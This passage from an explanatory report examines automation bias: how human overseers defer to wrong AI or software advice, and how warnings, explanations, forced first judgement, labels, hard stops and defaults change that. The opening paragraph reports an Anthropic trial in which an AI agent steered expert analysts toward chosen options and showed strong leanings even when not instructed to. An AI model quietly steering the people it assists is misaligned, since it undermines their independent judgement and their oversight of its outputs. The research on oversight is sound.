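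Cornelißen lists several limits of the trial. It used one task with artificial data, the analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They also told the agent to take a side, which an ordinary agent would not be told to do. But without this instruction, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so ordinary agents can have strong leanings too.

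### Changing information and options separately

All these measures show how much people defer, and the best also show that the system caused the deference. To find out why people defer, an organisation can separately change what they know and what they can do.

Suppose the insurance company randomly divides its reviewers into four groups and gives every group the same wrong recommendations. The first group sees an error cue, an on-screen note naming the document that contradicts the recommendation. The second group has wider options. Its reviewers can put a claim on hold or send it to a specialist, as well as accept the recommendation or override it with the 20-minute form. The third group gets both changes, and the fourth gets neither. The table shows invented figures for the share of wrong recommendations each group followed.

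| | No error cue | Error cue |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow options | 80% | 76% |
| Wide options | 60% | 30% |

The two changes together reduce the share by 50 percentage points, from 80% to 30%. How much of this is due to each change depends on which one the company counts first:

| Order | Due to information | Due to options |
|---|---|---|
| Cue first, then options | 80 − 76 = 4 | 76 − 30 = 46 |
| Options first, then cue | 60 − 30 = 30 | 80 − 60 = 20 |
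| Average of the two orders | 17 | 33 |

Both orders use the same data, so neither gives the true split. The cue alone removes 4 points and the options alone remove 20. The other 26 disappear only when reviewers have both, because a reviewer has to notice an error and also have a practical way to act on it. Averaging the two orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value, gives each change half of these 26 points, but that division is a convention and nothing in the data supports it.

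The four original percentages are more useful to a manager than being told that the problem is "two thirds structural". They show that the cue has almost no effect while the form is the only way to disagree, but is very effective once reviewers can put a claim on hold. If the company can make only one change, it should let reviewers put claims on hold. If they already can, it should add the cue.

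A large effect from the cue would suggest that reviewers had overlooked the evidence, but they could have done so because they were careless or because the old screen made it hard to find. In this example, reviewers with both changes still follow 30% of the wrong advice, perhaps because of overtrust, haste or something nobody has thought of.

The company should also measure the share of correct recommendations rejected in each group. With six wrong recommendations a day, a 50-point drop in the share the reviewer follows prevents three wrong decisions. But if the same changes led the reviewer to reject another 10% of the 54 correct recommendations, they would add more than five wrong decisions. Putting a correct recommendation on hold may only cause a delay, so the company should count holds separately from overrides.

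A test like this needs many wrong recommendations. By the usual standards, in which a real effect has an 80% chance of reaching significance, detecting the fall from 60% to 30% would take about 40 per group, and detecting the fall from 80% to 76% would take nearly 1,700. Showing that the cue works better with wide options than with narrow ones would take about 90 per group. Decisions by the same reviewer tend to resemble each other, so the real numbers would have to be higher.

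### What can go wrong with the test

The test works only if the company can change reviewers' options without changing their beliefs, which may not be possible. A new "hold" button suggests that the company expects some recommendations to be wrong, so reviewers might start checking more even if they never press it. The company would then mistake an effect of this information for an effect of the option. To check for this, it could ask each group how often they think the software is wrong. It could also tell a fifth group that the button will arrive next month. These reviewers would receive the same hint but couldn't yet use the button, so any fall in their deference would have to come from something other than the option.

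Error cues can have the opposite problem. A reviewer may already know that a recommendation is wrong but approve it for fear of a manager. If the company's own software displays a warning, the reviewer can reject the recommendation and point to the warning if anyone complains. The company would then wrongly conclude from the test that the reviewer had lacked information. To check for this, it could show some reviewers a cue that their managers can also see, and others a cue that managers will never see. If only the cue that managers can see reduces deference, the reviewers probably needed protection more than information.

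Experiments with volunteers may also misstate deference, in either direction, because volunteers lack the pressures of a workplace. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, describes the task in Anthropic's trial as relatively low-stakes and value-neutral, and suggests that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them. If so, experiments with volunteers overstate deference. But volunteers also have no licence to lose and, unlike some Polish advisers, no managers who discourage overrides, so the experiments could instead understate it. They are especially likely to understate the effect of options that are formally available but risky to use.

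Even realistic tasks can impose the wrong kind of time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that pathologists usually run short of time because they have too many cases, not because each case has a time limit. They can spend longer on difficult cases and less on easy ones, which a ten-second limit doesn't allow.

### Comparing people with systems

An organisation that can't run an experiment can still compare how much deference varies between people with how much it varies between systems. Suppose four insurance reviewers each use one program for car claims and another for travel claims. They follow 70%, 75%, 75% and 80% of the car program's wrong advice, and 30%, 35%, 35% and 40% of the travel program's. Within each program the reviewers differ by at most 10 points, while the programs' averages differ by 40, so the investigator should look first at how the two jobs are set up. If the reviewers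 instead ranged from 20% to 90% and kept roughly the same order with both programs, the investigator should start with differences between the reviewers.

Small samples exaggerate the differences between reviewers. If every reviewer had a true rate of 75% and saw 20 wrong recommendations, their measured rates would typically fall between about 55% and 95%.

Two recent studies that held the system constant reached different conclusions about expertise. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports on 20 professionals who used the same AI agent for the same data-science assessment and described their thoughts as they worked. Those who delegated more to the agent got further, but their solutions were more often invalid. Experts were more willing to leave work unfinished so that they could break the task down and examine what the agent had done. The second study is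 Anthropic's trial. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (IT之家, 2026), another Chinese account of the trial, none of research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence.

The tasks may explain the difference. Solutions to the data-science assessment could be invalid, so expertise gave people a reason to reject some of the agent's work. In Anthropic's trial, both options were defensible, and an expert who knew that would have had less reason to object to either. Alternatively, the trial may have had too few people to detect an effect of experience.

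The pathology experiment allows a rough comparison between the effects of a personal characteristic and a feature of the job. Its statistical model implies that experts with more than 15 years of experience gave the AI's advice about 0.18 less weight than those with less than five, whereas the ten-second countdown raised the weight by 0.06. Experience therefore seems to have mattered more than the countdown. But this result depends on the people and conditions compared. Only two of the experts had less than five years of experience, and a five-second limit might have had a much larger effect.

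The amount of variation between reviewers doesn't prove that the cause is cognitive or structural. Reviewers may differ because one has a stricter manager than another, which is a structural cause, and a whole department may behave alike because it learned the same misconception in the same training course, which is a cognitive one. Systems can also differ in how obvious their errors are. If errors in car claims are harder to spot, reviewers will follow more of them however well the company has designed the job.

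The company can avoid some of these problems by redesigning one program while the same people keep using it, and planting equally difficult errors before and after the change. If they suddenly followed a smaller share of the wrong advice, the drop would be hard to attribute to their personalities. If deference to the other, unchanged program fell just as much, the cause would more likely be something that affected both, such as a new manager or news of a serious mistake.

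## Changing what people know or how they think

If reviewers approve wrong recommendations because they know too little about the software or pay too little attention to the evidence, then improving their knowledge or attention should make them follow wrong advice less often, even if the buttons, deadlines and penalties stay the same. An organisation that tries such a change is testing the cognitive explanation as well as a remedy. This is the half of the two-by-two test that changes the information but not the options.

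Different mechanisms call for different changes. A reviewer who overtrusts the software needs a better idea of how often it fails, and one who misunderstands it needs to know which errors it makes. A reviewer who is saving effort needs a reason to open the file. A remedy can therefore fail because it addresses the wrong mechanism, even when the cause is cognitive. It can also seem to succeed when it has only made reviewers suspicious of all the software's advice, so the share of correct advice they reject matters here too.

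### Training and warnings

The obvious remedy is to tell people that the system makes mistakes. The EU's AI Act calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system as one possible way to reduce the bias.

There is little evidence that changing what people know or how they think reduces automation bias. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, but only a handful tested training or a warning. In the most encouraging one, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) had 93 people choose between job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who learned that the AI could be wrong checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and people who checked more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Stressing participants' responsibility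 for the decision had no significant effect on checking.

This is incomplete support for the cognitive explanation. The warning increased checking, but the link between checking and accuracy could partly reflect other differences between people who check a lot and people who check less.

Other attempts, including Skitka's "Verify" messages and the warning to Lyell's students, had less effect. Romeo and Conti report that Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave 92 radiologists favourable or unfavourable information about AI before they read mammograms, and found no significant difference between the groups. Tatasciore and Loft gave 160 students feedback meant to match their trust to the system's reliability, but it did not help them recognise wrong advice.

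First impressions of an AI system may affect how much people rely on it. Nourani and colleagues varied whether 116 people first saw a system's strengths or its weaknesses. Those who saw the strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. An organisation that trains its reviewers on a demonstration in which everything works is probably teaching them to stop checking for errors.

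Knowledge of the subject seems to help more than general knowledge about AI. Dikmen and Burns had 40 university students assess loans with an AI system, and giving them knowledge about lending made them rely less on its wrong predictions. Kücking and colleagues found that, among 210 nurses and physicians who assessed wounds, those with training in wound care were less likely to agree with false recommendations. The study did not assign that training at random, so the people who had sought it out may have been better at the work anyway. But the pattern makes sense, because a reviewer who has been warned that some recommendations are wrong still needs knowledge of the subject to identify them.

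A little knowledge about AI might do harm. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 people to identify aircraft with AI advice. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to reject the advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most relied on it about as much as they should. A half-day course could therefore move people from rejecting AI advice to relying on it too much. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in what they knew, and did not test the effect of a course.

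*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that seems well suited to training. In Catalonia, a system called RisCanvi estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The system does not display the 18% figure, and officials are probably unaware of it.

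These two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the first covers all prisoners and the second covers only those rated high risk. If the system rates most prisoners as low risk and is usually right about them, officials could be right to agree with it nearly all the time. Telling them about the 18% might still be worthwhile, but it is unknown whether this would change their decisions about high-risk prisoners.

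### Explanations of the advice

Unlike a warning, which applies equally to every recommendation, an explanation gives the reasons for a particular one, so in principle it should help people tell good advice from bad. If the insurance company's software listed the documents it used for each recommendation, a reviewer might notice that it had left out an invoice.

The results have mostly been disappointing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether they were right or wrong. Teams of people and AI were no more accurate with explanations than when the AI gave only its answer and its confidence. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) concludes from earlier research that explanations alone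 do not reduce overreliance and sometimes increase it by raising trust.

Varying the explanation has not helped much. Romeo and Conti report that Naiseh and colleagues tested four kinds on 41 people screening chemotherapy prescriptions and found no significant improvement in detecting wrong recommendations. Jacobs and colleagues found that very simple explanations misled psychiatrists the most when the AI was wrong. In a hiring task with 1,403 people, Cecil and colleagues found that complex explanations added to the mental load and did not undo the harm from wrong advice. Heatmaps, which colour the part of an image that influenced the AI, improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists focused on the coloured areas and neglected the rest.

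Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, offer a cognitive account of these failures. Evaluating an AI's explanation takes effort, so people seldom do it case by case. Instead, they form a general impression of the AI's competence, and the mere presence of an explanation improves that impression.

Their own experiment shows that people can completely overlook a useful explanation. They recruited 199 people online to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, which were wrong in a quarter of the questions because it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. The explanation listed every ingredient the AI had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see that, say, the rice was missing.

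Hardly anyone used this. On the questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion with an explanation picked the right ingredient to remove 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. No group saw the suggestion without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanation itself helped or hurt. But the evidence people needed was on the screen and they mostly failed to act on it, which fits the idea that they were saving effort.

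At least one study is an exception. Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with an AI's help, and Romeo and Conti report that explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy. This suggests that people weigh the effort of reading an explanation against the effort of working out the answer themselves. If so, a good explanation works by making the AI's answer easier to check, which changes the job as much as it changes what the reviewer knows.

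When explanations fail to reduce automation bias, that is evidence against the simple idea that people defer because nobody gave them reasons. It is much weaker evidence against the cognitive account as a whole, because an explanation can't change what people know if they don't read it.

### Judging before seeing the advice

If people don't engage with the evidence, a designer can try to make them. Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. In one, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for it. In the third, they had to make their own decision before seeing the suggestion, and could then change it. All three groups eventually had the same choices and could see the same explanations as the groups that got the suggestion immediately.

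When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people in the forcing groups followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% in the groups without forcing. They picked the right ingredient in 27% of these questions, compared with 8% without forcing. Since forcing did not change the available answers, this improvement is good evidence that inattention caused some of the deference.

It is weaker evidence for forced first judgement in particular. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, and the 16-point drop is for all three combined. People who had to click for the suggestion might also have followed it less because some never clicked. When Buçinca and colleagues counted the complete decision, including the replacement ingredient, people followed the wrong advice 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without, a difference that could be chance. And 27% is far below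 the 49% that people achieved with no AI.

The forcing designs also barely changed overall accuracy. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and forcing raised accuracy on those by 19 points. The averages therefore imply that accuracy on the other questions fell from about 72% to about 67%, which nearly cancels the gain. Whether forcing is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to follow a wrong recommendation than to reject a right one.

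Forcing also seems to have been least helpful to the people most likely to skip the thinking it was meant to prompt. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", the degree to which someone enjoys effortful thinking. On complete decisions where the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on it. Among people who scored low, accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant.

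Agudo and colleagues studied forced first judgement on its own. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also rated each defendant. It was right about the first two cases and contradicted the witnesses in the third. Half the participants gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's rating. The others saw the rating first, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgement.

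In the third case, 66% of those who judged first got it right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the wrong rating. This difference measures the harm the wrong rating did to the second group, not the benefit of judging first, because the first group had not yet seen the rating. The test of the remedy came when the first group saw it too. Their accuracy fell to 43%, which was not significantly different from the 34% of people who had confirmed or modified the rating at the start.

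Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were initially right. After they saw the AI's wrong rating, 32 were right, only 10 agreed with the AI, and the other 32 must have settled on "medium". So wrong advice can lead people to abandon a correct judgement without adopting the advice itself. An investigator who counted only switches to the AI's answer would have missed most of this damage.

The second experiment, with 260 people, nine cases and clearer evidence, had much the same result. Before seeing the advice, people in the judge-first group were closer to the verdict that the witnesses supported. After seeing it, 31% of them were right about all three cases with wrong advice, compared with 30% in the other group. Everyone had read the same short statements and nobody faced a penalty for disagreeing, so neither a failure to look at the evidence nor the difficulty of overriding the AI explains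 the drop after the advice very well. People may have doubted their own reading, or thought it wise to move partway toward the AI's answer.

Judging first sometimes helps. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), which Agudo and colleagues describe, people predicted whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Those who judged both before and after seeing the algorithm's assessment were the most accurate. But Cabitza and colleagues, whose work Romeo and Conti review, found that some doctors who diagnosed first stuck to their opinion when the AI contradicted it, while others became too trusting of an AI that had agreed with them.

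Professionals might benefit more than volunteers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, as Buçinca's study did. All four studies that did not find bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier studies could come from people who had no incentive to review the advice properly.

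A trial with physicians suggests that this hope is optimistic. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, summarises the trial, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026). Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the system had become worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

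One group of physicians formed a view before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve their performance, and in the final block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Because there were so few physicians, the gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but better evidence that it has no large benefit.

The final block was also unusual because the AI was always wrong. Physicians were right 58% of the time, so they must have rejected its answer in at least 58% of cases, which is far from blind obedience. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sound and the visual display, so the physicians' own evidence was confusing. A person whose first judgement rests on such evidence has little basis for rejecting the AI's answer. Neely adds that 38% of the participants were still in training and that real systems seldom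 fail so abruptly.

Together with Agudo's experiments, the trial suggests that forced first judgement makes people look at the evidence but does not make them stick to what they saw. It should therefore help those who would otherwise have skipped the evidence. If reviewers record the right answer and then abandon it, the investigator can rule out a failure to look and concentrate on why they changed their answer.

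### Labels that name a machine or a person

People might also defer because the advice comes from a machine. Researchers can test this by giving everyone the same advice and changing only its stated source.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) report an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a checklist that marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The proposed mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four correct answers and deserved 8. In the lenient version, the student had one correct answer and deserved 2. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the other half read that an AI had. The teachers then entered the mark they thought fair.

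A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been off by 3 points. In the harsh version, teachers were off by an average of 1.38 points when the mark was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 when it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the error under the human label. In the lenient version, the average error was 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that chance could easily explain.

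This is unusually clear evidence for a cognitive cause. Both groups had the same information, could choose any mark, and faced no penalty for disagreeing, so only their beliefs about the source can explain the difference. But the effect is small compared with the remaining error, since even teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague left nearly half of the harsh mistake in place. Removing the word "AI" from the screen would have helped a little with harsh marks and probably not at all with lenient ones.

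It is less certain why the label mattered, and Goulas and colleagues call their evidence on this suggestive. The researchers asked teachers afterwards what they thought of the grader, and estimate that its perceived ability accounts for 73% of the effect and its perceived responsibility for 47%. These shares overlap, so they sum to more than 100%. Teachers also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that they accepted harsh marks because the AI seemed more competent.

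Other experiments have found no general preference for machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), whose work Romeo and Conti review, expected to find automation bias in public-sector decisions. They gave people in the Netherlands a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, then asked them to decide about the teachers' employment contracts. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert.

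They used the advice selectively instead. In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants were more inclined to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when the teacher had a Dutch one. The source of the advice again made no significant difference. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find the selective pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, which would mean that it worked as a warning.

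Dutch police officers also used advice selectively. In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust.

Selective use is still a cognitive cause, but it calls for a different remedy. Telling people that computers make mistakes gives them another reason to reject advice they already dislike, but no reason to question advice that matches their prejudices. Requiring people to make their own judgement before they see the advice could make this worse, because those who have committed to a prejudiced answer may then dismiss advice that would have corrected it.

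The AI label clearly had an effect in Klingbeil's trust game but had none in the Dutch experiments. The tasks differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why the results differed. People's stated opinions of a source can also be a poor guide to how they use it. Romeo and Conti describe radiologists who rated advice labelled as AI lower in quality than human advice but relied on it anyway.

### What a failed warning shows

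Suppose the insurance company tells its reviewers that one recommendation in ten is wrong, and they go on approving everything. The cause could still be cognitive rather than structural, because the warning may have had no effect on it. The reviewers may have deleted the message or assumed that it was about somebody else's claims, or they may have believed it and still not felt like opening 60 files.

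A warning can also fail when reviewers believe it and do their best. With the override form, a reviewer still has time for only about 21 proper checks a day. A reviewer who was approving everything unread could cut the share of wrong advice followed from 100% to about 65%. One who was already checking 21 claims could not improve without some way of guessing which claims were suspicious. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a proposal by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that treats time to assess an AI system's output and knowledge of the system as separate conditions.

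The company can learn more from a failure if it measures the steps between the warning and the decision. It could ask reviewers how many errors they expect, and record which files they open and for how long.

| What the warning changed | What to investigate next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Whether reviewers read the warning, understood it and believed it |
| The number of errors they expect | Whether they have time to check, and whether they are willing to |
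| The number they expect and how much they check | Whether they can recognise an error, trust their own reading and afford to disagree |

The heart-sound trial mostly belongs in the first row because few physicians noticed that the system had deteriorated. The pilots who knew the rule but still shut down an engine after a false fire message seem to belong in the second row. Agudo's participants belong in the third because they had read the evidence, and many had judged it correctly before they deferred to the system.

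The third row mixes cognitive and structural causes, and more information about the software will not separate them. The company could instead ask reviewers to note, where no manager will see it, which recommendations they believe are wrong. If reviewers miss the errors there too, they may need better training in how to read a claim. Reviewers who correctly mark the errors but still approve the claims already know enough, and the company should look at what happens to people who disagree.

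## Changing which actions are available

If overseers defer because of the options they have, changing those options should change what they do, even if the advice stays the same. For example, adding a "hold" button might stop a reviewer from approving recommendations they have privately marked as wrong, but a reviewer who never opens the file would have no reason to use it.

Much of the best evidence comes from studies of doctors prescribing drugs and volunteers forecasting exam results, not from studies of people overseeing AI. These studies can still show how strongly the available options affect behaviour, and what else changes when those options change.

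### A block on a dangerous prescription

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists used to phone clinicians who ordered both drugs for the same patient, but some clinicians kept prescribing them together.

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of a stronger measure, which began in 2006. Half of nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them junior doctors, continued to get the phone call. For the other half, the ordering software blocked the second drug and displayed a pop-up window describing the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". Clinicians could get around the block by calling the pharmacy, or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent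 a particular type of pneumonia. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop" because getting around it was deliberately inconvenient.

The block appeared 194 times. In 57% of these cases, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, which the researchers had defined as the desired response. The other group placed 148 orders that would have triggered the block, and made the desired response in 13.5% of them. Strom and Schinnar report that the block made clinicians 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds of reordering. Clinicians repeated 43% of orders with the block and 86.5% without it, a reduction of about half.

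Ignorance of the risk can't easily explain this difference, since pharmacists were warning the other group by phone. But the pop-up also appeared at the moment of ordering and used the word "prohibited", so part of the effect may have come from the message rather than the block.

A companion trial suggests that the message alone would have done little. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested an alert about warfarin and a group of common painkillers. Clinicians had to respond to the alert, but it did not block the order. They responded as desired to 25% of these alerts and to 28% of ordinary alerts that they could ignore. The comparison between the two trials isn't exact, because they involved different drugs and clinicians may have taken the painkillers less seriously.

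The block worked best in its first three months. Its effect then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end. The clinicians had the same options throughout, but perhaps they had learned how to get an order through or had stopped reading the message.

### The exceptions it stopped

The block also delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient missed preventive treatment with it. Two others got warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The researchers found no sign in the medical records that the delays had harmed anyone, but the university's ethics board considered them serious enough to stop the trial after about six of its planned seven months. The board had originally doubted whether it was ethical to withhold the block from half the clinicians, because its members were so sure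 it would work.

The same constraint prevented errors and hindered justified exceptions, because the software could detect that a patient was about to get both drugs but not whether the patient needed both. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year at its hospitals receive the combination, sometimes for good reasons, as with some HIV patients. The designers built an exemption for one such reason into the pop-up, and clinicians used it seven times, but anyone with a different reason had to phone.

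The trial's main measure could not distinguish these outcomes. The trial recorded a "desired response" whether a clinician recognised a mistake, gave up on a drug the patient needed, or got through to the pharmacy after eleven minutes.

The ethics board had to weigh the orders the block stopped or delayed against the harm from delaying necessary treatment. If clinicians facing the block had reordered as often as the other group, they would have done so about 168 times. They did so 83 times, so by this rough estimate the block stopped or delayed about 85 orders. It also led to four known delays in necessary treatment. The 194 alerts involved only 52 patients, so the delays affected about one patient in 13. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because nobody had reviewed the records of the patients who received both drugs to see how many bled.

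The trial did not test automation bias, because before the block these clinicians were mostly ignoring warnings, which is closer to the opposite problem. The block made them defer to the software more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This is strong evidence that the available options affect behaviour, and it shows the risk of judging a design by how often people comply with it.

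Many studies of prescribing alerts measure compliance but not patient outcomes. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies and found that 58 reported better prescribing, but only 11 reported what happened to patients. Most of the studies failed the review's quality criteria. Prescribing improved in 8 of the 13 randomised trials and in 50 of the 56 other studies, so the weaker designs may have made alerts look more effective than they are.

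### Default quantities

A less drastic change is to keep every option available but fill one in by default. Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, tested this on opioid painkiller prescriptions at a medical centre in the Bronx, New York. They randomly divided 36 primary care clinics and emergency departments into two groups. In one, the software filled in 10 tablets on every new opioid prescription. The other kept the old settings, typically 30 tablets or a blank box. Prescribers in both groups could enter any number.

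The trial covered 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients. The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38% to 54% at the sites with the new default, and from 28% to 36% at the other sites. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Bachhuber and colleagues estimate that the default raised the share by 7.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 9.2) and cut the average prescription by 2.1 tablets. Doctors at all the sites were becoming more cautious about opioids, so without the comparison group the researchers would have credited the default with a rise of about 16 points, roughly twice the adjusted estimate.

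The effect lasted, whereas the block's had faded. The share of small prescriptions was slightly higher in the following year than in the first six months.

The default seems to have been wrong for some patients too. Its effect on repeat prescriptions was 4.8 points higher among patients who got stronger opioids than among those who got weaker ones, and its effect on emergency visits was 1.7 points higher. Bachhuber and colleagues suggest that some of these patients were in pain and came back for help, but the analysis was exploratory. Across all patients, the total opioid dose over 30 days did not fall significantly, so larger repeat prescriptions may have offset some of the initial reduction.

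Defaults can influence decisions for both structural and cognitive reasons. Accepting a prefilled number takes slightly less effort than replacing it, which is a structural cause. The strongest structural claims don't apply, though, because defaults don't remove or hide any action. A doctor might also accept the number because it looks like a recommendation, or without noticing it at all, and those causes are cognitive.

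Lack of knowledge is probably not the main cause. *Lowering Default Settings Reduced the Number of Pills Prescribed, UCSF Study Finds* (Fernandez, 2020) describes another trial, in which researchers varied the default number of opioid pills in emergency doctors' prescriptions. Maria Raven, the trial's senior author, found it striking that the change worked even though doctors already knew the risks of opioids. The doctors did not always accept the default, however. HCPLive, a medical news site, reports that they prescribed 2.9 fewer tablets on average with a default of 5 than with a default of 20. If everyone had accepted the default, the difference would have been 15.

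One way to investigate further is to remove the default, so that everyone has to type a number. An emergency department in Memphis removed its default of 20 tablets in 2018, and the average prescription fell from 18.2 tablets to 15.4, according to *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026). The study had no comparison group, so part of the drop may reflect the same general caution as in the Bronx.

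Senior surgeons prescribed about five fewer tablets once the default was gone, while surgeons in training barely changed. Lord and colleagues think the trainees may have absorbed the old default as their normal quantity, since both groups would have been treating similar patients. If so, the default had become a habit for the trainees. A structural explanation that blames the default fits the senior surgeons but no longer fits the trainees, who would need a different remedy.

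The same reasoning applies to a review screen where "accept" is preselected and, with more at stake, to a system that acts unless someone vetoes it.

### Permission to make small changes

Adding an option can also make people more willing to follow a system. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) looked for a way to keep people using good algorithms after learning the algorithms make mistakes. They asked 288 people to forecast how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants could use their own forecasts or a statistical model's, knew the model was wrong by 17.5 points on average, and earned up to $5 for accuracy.

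When people had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, only 32% chose the model. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much permission was necessary. The last column covers only people who chose the model.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment made |
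|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 points | 68% | 1.3 points |
| 5 points | 71% | 2.6 points |
| 10 points | 71% | 5.0 points |

People were about as willing to use the model when they could change its forecasts by 2 points as when they could change them by 10. Even if every adjustment had been in the right direction, 2-point changes could have reduced the model's average error only from 17.5 points to 15.5. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecasts, but not necessarily more. They inferred this from people's choices and did not measure the feeling of control.

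The effect also occurs with human forecasts. In a further experiment, letting participants adjust forecasts by up to 5 points raised the share who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%.

In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts, saw how accurate they had been, and then chose a method for the next ten. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process than those who had to use it unchanged, and more of them chose the model with no adjustments for the second round (30% compared with 12%). So being allowed to adjust the model made some people more willing to give up that option. However, the people who could not adjust it had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had not seen how inaccurate they would have been.

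Relying more on the model helped in this task. In the second round, people who chose limited adjustments were off by an average of 17.9 points, those who chose to adjust freely by 20.3, and those who used only their own judgement by 24.5. Participants chose their own methods, but this ranking makes sense when the model is more accurate than its users.

An overseer's job is different because the organisation wants them to catch the cases where the system is badly wrong. An overseer who can change a forecast by only 2 points cannot correct one that is wrong by 40. Being allowed to make small changes does affect the result, so it is not quite a pseudo-option, but it could make overseers content with a system they can't effectively correct. A company that added a comment box or an option for small adjustments to its review screen might therefore see higher satisfaction and more agreement with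 the system, and mistake both for better oversight.

Dietvorst and colleagues add that tight limits may reduce accuracy when people have important information that the algorithm lacks. They did not test this, and their participants saw the same nine facts about each student that the model used.

### A faulty score at a child-welfare hotline

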